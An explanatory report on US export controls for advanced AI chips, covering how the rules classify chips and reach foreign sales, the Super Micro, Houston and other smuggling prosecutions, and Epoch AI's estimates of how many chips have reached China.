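# Enforcing export controls on AI chips: allied coordination, policing and rule changes

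## What do the AI chip controls forbid, and who enforces them?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the processors that firms such as Nvidia and AMD design and that data centers use to train and run AI models. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules, which are part of the broader Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026.

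A seller can ship an advanced chip to much of the world without a license, but needs one to ship the same chip to China, and BIS may refuse it. This difference makes the controls hard to enforce, because someone can buy a chip lawfully in one country and move it to another in a suitcase or shipping container, where it works just as well. Diversion means sending a chip on to a destination, user or use that the rules or the license do not allow.

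### The purpose, and the case against

Officials first justified the controls on military grounds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was putting vast resources into modernizing its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of turning civilian technology to military use. The rule was aimed at advanced chips and at supercomputers in China. Four years later the emphasis had moved to AI models themselves. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. Commercial rivalry is not among these reasons, although some practitioners see a broader aim. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison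 Foerster, describes an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military.

The main objection to the controls is that they may weaken the American lead they are meant to protect. AI chips are commercial products with mostly civilian buyers. Refusing those buyers costs American designers revenue that would help pay for the next generation of chips, and it gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which then improve faster. The US government has accepted a version of this argument. When it opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The strength of the objection depends largely on whether Chinese factories can make a close substitute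 in quantity. If they can, a refused sale mostly helps a competitor; otherwise, it leaves the buyer with less computing power. The administration evidently did not see the objection as a reason to abandon controls, since it tightened the rules on overseas data centers ten months after allowing the H200 sales.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled good from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, such as when a Malaysian company sells its Nvidia servers to another firm in Malaysia.

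In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a BIS case in this last category, after its subsidiary in China passed chipmaking items to a blacklisted factory there, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Exporters also can't avoid the rules by naming a stopover as the destination. BIS treats a shipment as an export to the country where it is finally going, so goods that the sender plans to route through Singapore to Shenzhen are an export to China.

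Whether a good under the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS puts sensitive goods on the Commerce Control List, where each has a classification number. Everything else under the EAR is labeled EAR99 and usually needs no license. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Advanced AI chips need a license for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which reflect national security and missile concerns, and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one for Macau and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

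Whether a seller needs a license can depend on who the buyer is and how the chip will be used, even when the chip and the country are the same. For example, an ordinary Japanese company can receive an H100, the Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI training after 2022, without a license. The seller needs a license if the buyer is the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A license is also required if the buyer is a Japanese firm on a US blacklist or, under the November 2026 rule, if the seller knows that the chip will go into a Japanese data center that rents computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

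### Which chips count

The classification number that matters most is 3A090. It rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does each second with how long the numbers in those calculations are. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

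MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of an AI model's computation. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. So in practice, TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length.

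Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

BIS uses the highest TPP a chip reaches at any bit length, so a manufacturer cannot choose the format that gives the lowest TPP. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, but their TPP can stay the same. In BIS's worked example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Datasheets often give a much higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary "dense" speed, as in the H100 calculation above.

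If the only limit were on total processing performance (TPP), a buyer could get around it by wiring together many smaller chips that each stayed under it. So BIS also uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic circuitry (counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors).

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
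| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 600 square millimeters of logic has a density of about 6.7 and falls under paragraph a, as the H100 does. A chip with the same TPP but 800 square millimeters of logic has a density of 5 and falls under paragraph b, which has somewhat lighter license requirements. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 800 square millimeters of logic falls under neither paragraph. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this two-paragraph layout in October 2023, replacing the original test.

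Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside these two paragraphs if their TPP is under 4,800. The most powerful gaming cards exceed that figure, though sellers can use a license exception for some shipments. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Related classifications cover computers that contain a controlled chip, so an H100 remains controlled when it is built into a server.

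### How US law reaches a chip in Malaysia

Most advanced AI chips have never been in the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, other firms in Asia build them into servers, and a distributor may sell the servers in Malaysia. American jurisdiction over that sale depends on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

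BIS sets out two tests for the version for advanced computing. A chip meets the first if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology. Modern chip factories use American tools and design software throughout, so a leading-edge AI chip made in Taiwan almost certainly meets this test. A chip meets the second test if it falls under 3A090 or a related classification, wherever in the world it is going. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026, even as it repealed most of a broader licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

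The foreign direct product rule reaches further than an older rule on American content. Under the older rule, a foreign product generally comes under the EAR only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. The foreign direct product rule sets no minimum share, so it can cover an AI chip that contains no American parts.

A chip covered by US export controls stays covered when it is resold or shipped abroad. The EAR cover American-made goods "wherever located", and the foreign direct product rule puts Taiwanese-made AI chips in much the same position. Suppose a server containing TSMC-made chips is shipped from Taiwan to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to a second Malaysian company, which ships it to Shenzhen. US law applies to all three steps, including the sale within Malaysia, even if none of the companies is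 American.

### Licenses and the Entity List

A company that needs a license applies to BIS, which reviews the application under the policy for that kind of transaction. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can show why its case should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, use and safeguards without presuming denial.

For years, applications to send advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and less advanced chips to case-by-case review. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* puts the ceiling at a total processing performance (TPP) of just under 21,000, with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. The H100 is well below that TPP limit.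 Applicants must meet conditions including customer screening and independent testing of the chips in an American laboratory.

The easier policy applies only to shipments from the United States. Applications for reexports, exports from abroad and transfers of the same chips to or within China still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A reseller in Malaysia therefore cannot expect to use the new route to sell H200s to China, even though a Chinese buyer might be able to get identical chips from the United States with a license.

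BIS can also restrict particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organizations. No one may send them listed goods without a license, wherever they are. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Secretary list foreign persons whom the government judges a threat to national security or foreign policy. For some entries, BIS adds a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to far more goods than AI chips, so a listed company can lose access to ordinary foreign-made components.

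The list identifies companies by name, and its chief weakness against smugglers is that they can register a new company in days. In September 2025, BIS tried to fix part of this with a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule would not cover a front company whose owners have no formal tie to the customer.

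### What a seller has to know

Suppose an American distributor ships servers to a buyer in a country to which exports need no license, and the buyer sends them to China. Whether the distributor has broken the law depends on what it knew. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty that something is so or will happen and awareness that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the distributor consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

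Investigators therefore look for "red flags", signs that should have made a seller question the sale. The 2025 prosecution of ALX Solutions, a small California company, involved typical ones. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors alleged that its operators labeled controlled chips as EAR99, sold them to companies with no history of using such equipment, and listed freight forwarders, which only move cargo, as the final customers. The money came from firms in China and Hong Kong that the shipping papers did not list as recipients. ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips. BIS guidance from May 2025 adds a physical check, which is hard to fake, of whether the supposed data center has the electricity, cooling and floor space for the number of chips ordered.

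None of these signs proves diversion, and an honest start-up might show several of them. The knowledge standard is therefore hard to meet in a case against a large supplier, which can usually say that it screened the buyer and received plausible answers. One practical effect of adding Malaysia, Singapore and the others to the list of controlled destinations is that shipping there without the required license is a violation whatever the seller believed about the buyer's plans.

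### Who enforces the rules

BIS does most of the work of administering and enforcing the controls. It classifies goods, decides on licenses, maintains the Entity List and has its own investigators. It also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit or contact a buyer to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. When it finds a violation, it can bring a civil case, generally without having to prove intent. The case may end in a fine, outside audits or an order barring the offender from taking part in US exports. BIS does not always write the rules itself, however. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and drafted the text.

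The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Its prosecutors must show that the accused acted willfully or knowingly, and a conviction can mean prison. Civil and criminal cases often proceed together. In July 2025, Morrison Foerster report, an American maker of chip-design software resolved both kinds of case over exports to a Chinese organization on the Entity List, with a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. Customs officers inspect outgoing cargo and can hold it at the port. Investigations can begin with such a hold, a failed end-use check or a tip from an employee.

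All of these powers are strongest on American soil. Congress has authorized BIS to investigate and check shipments abroad, but the agency's regulations commit its officials to act "with due care in the jurisdiction of a foreign nation" and, as far as possible, within the host country's laws. An American agent cannot force open a warehouse in Johor or seize a server in Bangkok. Local police and customs officers can, but they enforce their own country's laws, which a dealer who broke US export rules may not have broken. Extradition often fails for the same reason, since it usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Without local help, the United States can still put the dealer on the Entity List, pressure its suppliers, or file charges and wait for the suspect to travel somewhere they can be arrested.

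The 2025 AI chip cases that Morrison Foerster summarizes involved defendants who worked through companies in California, Florida, New York and Virginia, although the alleged routes ran through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Hong Kong. American investigators can serve subpoenas and make arrests in those states, whereas a scheme that buys its servers in Asia and never uses an American port is much less likely to end up in an American court. The cases therefore don't show that most smuggling starts in the United States.

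## How do restricted chips reach China?

Most of the chips in the American smuggling cases were first bought in ordinary sales. Someone ordered them from a server maker or another established seller, paid, and named a buyer in a place where the seller could ship freely. The chips were diverted later, somewhere along a sales chain that has many intermediaries even when everyone in it is honest.

### From chip designer to data center

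After TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, Nvidia sells many of them on "baseboards", which join several chips so that they work together. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise add ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. A large customer may buy its servers straight from the builder. Other customers go through a distributor, which buys in bulk, or a reseller, which may never handle the goods. Freight forwarders and warehouses ship and store the servers along the way. A data-center operator then installs the servers and either uses them or rents them out over a network.

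With each handover, the seller knows less about who has the chips. Nvidia knows which builder took its chips, but it learns about the builder's customers mainly from the builder. The builder knows which company signed the order, can ask where the machines will go, and can send someone to look. If that company is a reseller, the builder relies on it to say who the next customer is. Transport firms often know least. In one Houston case, a logistics company typically received orders that gave only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions, according to a BIS agent's sworn statement (Fox 2025, *Criminal Complaint*).

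Chips can also reach China second-hand, after a period of lawful use. In Axios' *DOJ* (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson said that millions of the company's controlled chips are in service at businesses, homes and schools, and promised to work with the government and customers against "second-hand smuggling". Nvidia's longest-lasting tie to the chips it sells is technical support, which the company says it refuses to diverted systems, as Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). Refusing support makes a smuggled server less useful but does little to help Nvidia find it, because an owner who expects a refusal has no reason to ask for it.

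The US government follows the chain largely through paperwork. Exporters or their agents must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for cheaper goods that need a license. A sale between two companies inside the United States needs no such declaration, so a smuggler who buys from an American seller through an American company leaves officials with no declaration to check until the goods are ready to leave the country.

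### The Super Micro case

The largest American case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

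The alleged scheme relied on a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license.

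Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases from Super Micro, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. In the March charges, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, which would be about a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks. They give no figure for what reached China in any other period. The full amount may well be closer to $2.5 billion, since prosecutors allege a conspiracy to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers, but they have not yet had to prove either figure.

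Company-1 supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China (2026). As its orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to an account of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. BIS recommends that sellers check a customer's floor space, but a forged lease can defeat that check if the seller looks only at documents.

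In August 2025, Super Micro carried out a physical audit at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. KEYT, a California television station, reported the allegation that one auditor, instead of inspecting the servers in person, was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun sent the auditor photographs and videos of the staged machines.

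Commerce Department officials arranged their own inspection that December. The day before the visit, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker putting new labels and serial numbers on some of the same dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the officials' questions. The Justice Department describes this only as an attempt to pass the inspection, and it brought charges three months later, so the officials may not have been fooled. The August audit is the clearer failure. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed the replicas, which counting boxes and reading serial numbers cannot do.

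Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. By pleading guilty, he admitted taking part in a plan to get servers to China without licenses. His plea does not prove the allegations against Liaw and Chang, but EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

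Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026), and EconoTimes has since listed a court date of May 3. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

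On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese national Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in a new indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies is alleged to develop components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If proven, this would tie the smuggling to China's defense industry, though prosecutors would need more evidence to show that the chips themselves were used for military work.

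### The Houston network

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to MLex's (2025) summary of the Justice Department's announcement, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

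Prosecutors allege that a wider network had operated since November 2023. In Fox's account, it centered on a Hong Kong logistics company that obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. The purchasers told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where no license was needed. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth from a single US technology firm, partly with money from China. Workers at American warehouses covered up the Nvidia brand, and the export declarations listed the goods as adapters or similar parts. Shipping records showed that chips went on to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

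The seller either missed the Chinese money behind its customer or did not look for it. The customs declaration described a cheap, uncontrolled part, and officers open only some of the boxes that leave the country. Investigators instead acted on information they received on May 10, 2025, about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents, one of them undercover, went there two days later and saw people relabeling the goods. BIS then detained the shipment. The intended recipient believed the undercover agent had stolen it, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for its release.

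Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing. Both have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported. A change in US policy has helped their defense somewhat. On the day in December 2025 that the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the models in the case. Judge Kenneth Hoyt later ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications on the policy. He withdrew the order on June 15, 2026, and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

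Liz Cannon, who once supervised export cases at the Justice Department, suggested in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that prosecutors might call a licensing officer to testify that the president's comments did not change the policy in force at the time. That should answer the legal point, but jurors may still wonder how dangerous the export was if the government later agreed to license it.

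### Tampa, Los Angeles and the later cases

Prosecutors say that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used Janford Realtor, a property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The company had never completed a real-estate deal. Gerut reports that, according to prosecutors, 400 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. By May 2026 the government was seeking forfeiture of the H200s. A property company with no completed deals is an obvious warning sign for a chip seller, so customer screening in this case was either very weak or absent.

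The Los Angeles charges concern ALX Solutions, the small company with the mislabeled chips and the freight forwarders posing as customers. They cover exports from October 2022 to July 2025 that the company declared as bound for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors acknowledge that neither destination required a license then, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025, and each faces up to 20 years in prison. At the first hearing, the judge ordered Geng's release on a $250,000 bond and took no pleas.

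Sellers sometimes refuse orders. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. According to Gerut, English allegedly placed a $170 million order in October 2023 for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for China. The group allegedly faked certificates naming Thai companies as the users. A company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. In a message in the court records, Zheng told Kelly to take China out of a sales pitch because "We will draw attention from US government". As of May 2026 Zheng was in custody and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

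In October 2026, federal authorities arrested the Californian owner of Earthmade Computer. They accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with controlled Nvidia components to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. That is nearly twice the amount in the Houston announcement, but it is still only an accusation.

Prosecutors have also had at least one setback in court, when a judge excluded key evidence. EconoTimes reports the ruling in a review of five of the prosecutions, which have 14 defendants in total, but does not identify the case. The review also lists guilty pleas and judgments.

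### Where the safeguards gave way

In every case where prosecutors have described the route, the declared buyer was a company, whether in Southeast Asia or Texas, that the seller could supply without a license. No official reviewed the sale beforehand. The seller had to find out who the customer really was, but also stood to earn money from the order. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry watches the gray market in chips, told Gerut that people smuggle chips because "the money is just too good." Salespeople with quotas face the same financial pressure.

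A compliance department therefore needs the authority to enforce its refusals. The staff who stopped the $170 million order evidently had it. Super Micro's staff also acted on their suspicions, but the men who allegedly undid their work included a co-founder who sat on the board. It might have helped if the compliance team had answered to someone outside sales, or if a hold on an order of that size had been reported automatically to BIS. Stricter screening rules would not have helped much in that case.

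Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants enforcement to begin well before chips reach customs. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he points out that export laws stop chips from leaving the country but do not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. He proposes that Congress require sellers to examine customers more closely. In the Tampa and Houston cases, an American company placed the orders, and a few questions about its business or money might have stopped them. The requirement would do less against a foreign buyer with convincing documents and help from inside the manufacturer, and it could push smugglers toward resellers in Asia.

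The alleged forgeries were leases, user certificates, export declarations and stickers, all of which cost little to make. Inspectors would do better to look for things that are expensive to fake, such as a running server, a building with enough electricity for thousands of servers, or payments. The Houston company received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics firm, and more through front companies. In the Super Micro case, payments allegedly passed through banks in New York. Banks can see parts of the payment trail that a chip seller cannot, although each additional front company makes it harder to follow.

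Warehouses also deserve more attention. In both the Houston and Super Micro cases, the goods allegedly stopped at a logistics company where people relabeled or repacked them, and workers there could have seen that something was wrong. An agency with few inspectors could gain a lot by rewarding tips and keeping in regular contact with the firms that run these warehouses.

Criminal cases are a slow way to learn how chips are smuggled. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop, and the Super Micro scheme had allegedly been going for more than two years before the arrests. Smugglers have had time to change their methods. Some investigations may never have reached a prosecutor. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published in December 2026, a source said that cases "died inside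 Commerce" and that the department's own investigators had turned to the FBI. If that is right, the published cases partly reflect which investigations made it through the department, and they may not cover the busiest smuggling routes.

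## How many chips have been smuggled, and how can anyone tell?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power. They would supply most of it at the upper end of the interval, and at the lower end they would be a useful supplement to the chips that China makes or buys lawfully.

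The court cases cover only part of the smuggling, so researchers have to extrapolate. They can start from the known cases and guess how much smuggling went unnoticed, or they can start from the market in China, where selling a controlled Nvidia chip is legal and traders advertise openly. Epoch AI did both and combined the results.

The estimate is in H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit calculations relative to an H100. An older A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. The 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to a median estimate of about 466,000 physical chips.

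### A dozen known cases

Epoch AI began with a database of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. It left out attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s, and the largest is the Super Micro scheme. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up nine-tenths of that total, and both figures are uncertain. The Super Micro entry, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, counts all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases, not just the $510 million worth that prosecutors say reached China. The entry for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is about 111,000 H100-equivalents and is based on chips missing from its inventory. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap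 of about 50,000 is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show where the chips went.

If the database included only the $510 million from the Super Micro case and nothing from Megaspeed, its total would fall to roughly 59,000 H100-equivalents. That is probably too low, but the drop shows how much of the "known" smuggling is inferred.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI then adjusted the count in both directions. It took some chips off for false or exaggerated allegations and for shipments that never arrived, and it scaled the rest up for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

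total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The model uses a median of 80% for the general accuracy of the allegations, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. The median detection rate is about 25%, but the report gives two different ranges for it, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the total, because a higher detection rate means less hidden smuggling.

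The table shows estimates at three detection rates. The middle column applies the 80% accuracy figure to all 282,000 H100-equivalents. The right-hand column also accounts for uncertainty about the two largest cases. In the full model, the value of Super Micro servers that reached China ranges from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the number of diverted Megaspeed chips ranges from zero to 50,000. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the database total to about 191,000 H100-equivalents before the 80% figure is applied.

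| Share of smuggling detected | Total, all cases at full size | Total, two largest cases reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The full case-based model has a median of about 530,000, close to the right-hand column, and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The two differ because Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the total. The median of these totals is generally not the same as the total calculated from one middle value for each input.

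The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Measuring that rate would require knowing the total amount of smuggling, which is what the researchers are trying to estimate. Epoch AI drew on studies of other hidden offenses, including detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

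That seems reasonable, and the rate may be even higher, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers leaves more traces than a student with a suitcase. Investigators could miss most smugglers and still find most of the chips. But one undiscovered scheme the size of Super Micro's would add 141,000 H100-equivalents to the total. If investigations died inside the Commerce Department, as a source told CBS News, that would also suggest a lower rate. Large cases have continued to surface since April 2026. The $300 million worth of servers in the Earthmade case would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents at Super Micro's prices, although some may have been shipped after 2025.

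Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. The case-based model alone doesn't justify that much confidence. If its results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed curve for this kind of estimate, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000, so the extra confidence has to come from the evidence on sellers.

### Sellers inside China

The seller-based estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in mid-2024 and spoke to 25 of them. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI drew on reports like these to assume 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

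Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. The model's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, the midpoints of the vendor and sales ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or some 120,000 chips. A few very large sellers could raise that total a lot. The *Financial Times* reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. For that period, the model's range extends to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per vendor.

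Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without using a public seller. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries that reporters could find, and scaled up its total to include the rest. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The simulation combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average of a draw from each, with more weight on the case-based one. The combined median is about 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite that weighting. This is because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging the draws pulls the median upward.

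Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. That would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but the estimates share evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and the Super Micro servers may be some of the same machines that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China. The lower bound of 290,000 is therefore probably too high for a true 90% interval. If the simulation had picked one estimate at random instead of averaging them, the combined interval would have stayed about as wide as the separate ones.

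### Why the other estimates are not independent checks

Two earlier estimates gave similar totals. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had put the chance of more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 at 50%. New press reports led them to raise their central estimate about elevenfold.

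Their model has two smuggling routes. In one, 38 to 150 vendors each buy chips through small shell companies and sell between 17 and 1,000 a month. In the other, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on between 40% and 99% of them. The model assigns a 75% probability that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024, a 20% probability that both did, and a 5% probability that the whole framework is wrong.

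Allegations since then suggest that the paper may have given large buyers too little weight, at least for 2025. Megaspeed resembles the paper's cloud-company route, and Company-1 bought on a similar scale. But the paper also acknowledges a bias toward overestimating smuggling, because it modeled how smuggling could succeed and paid less attention to how it could fail.

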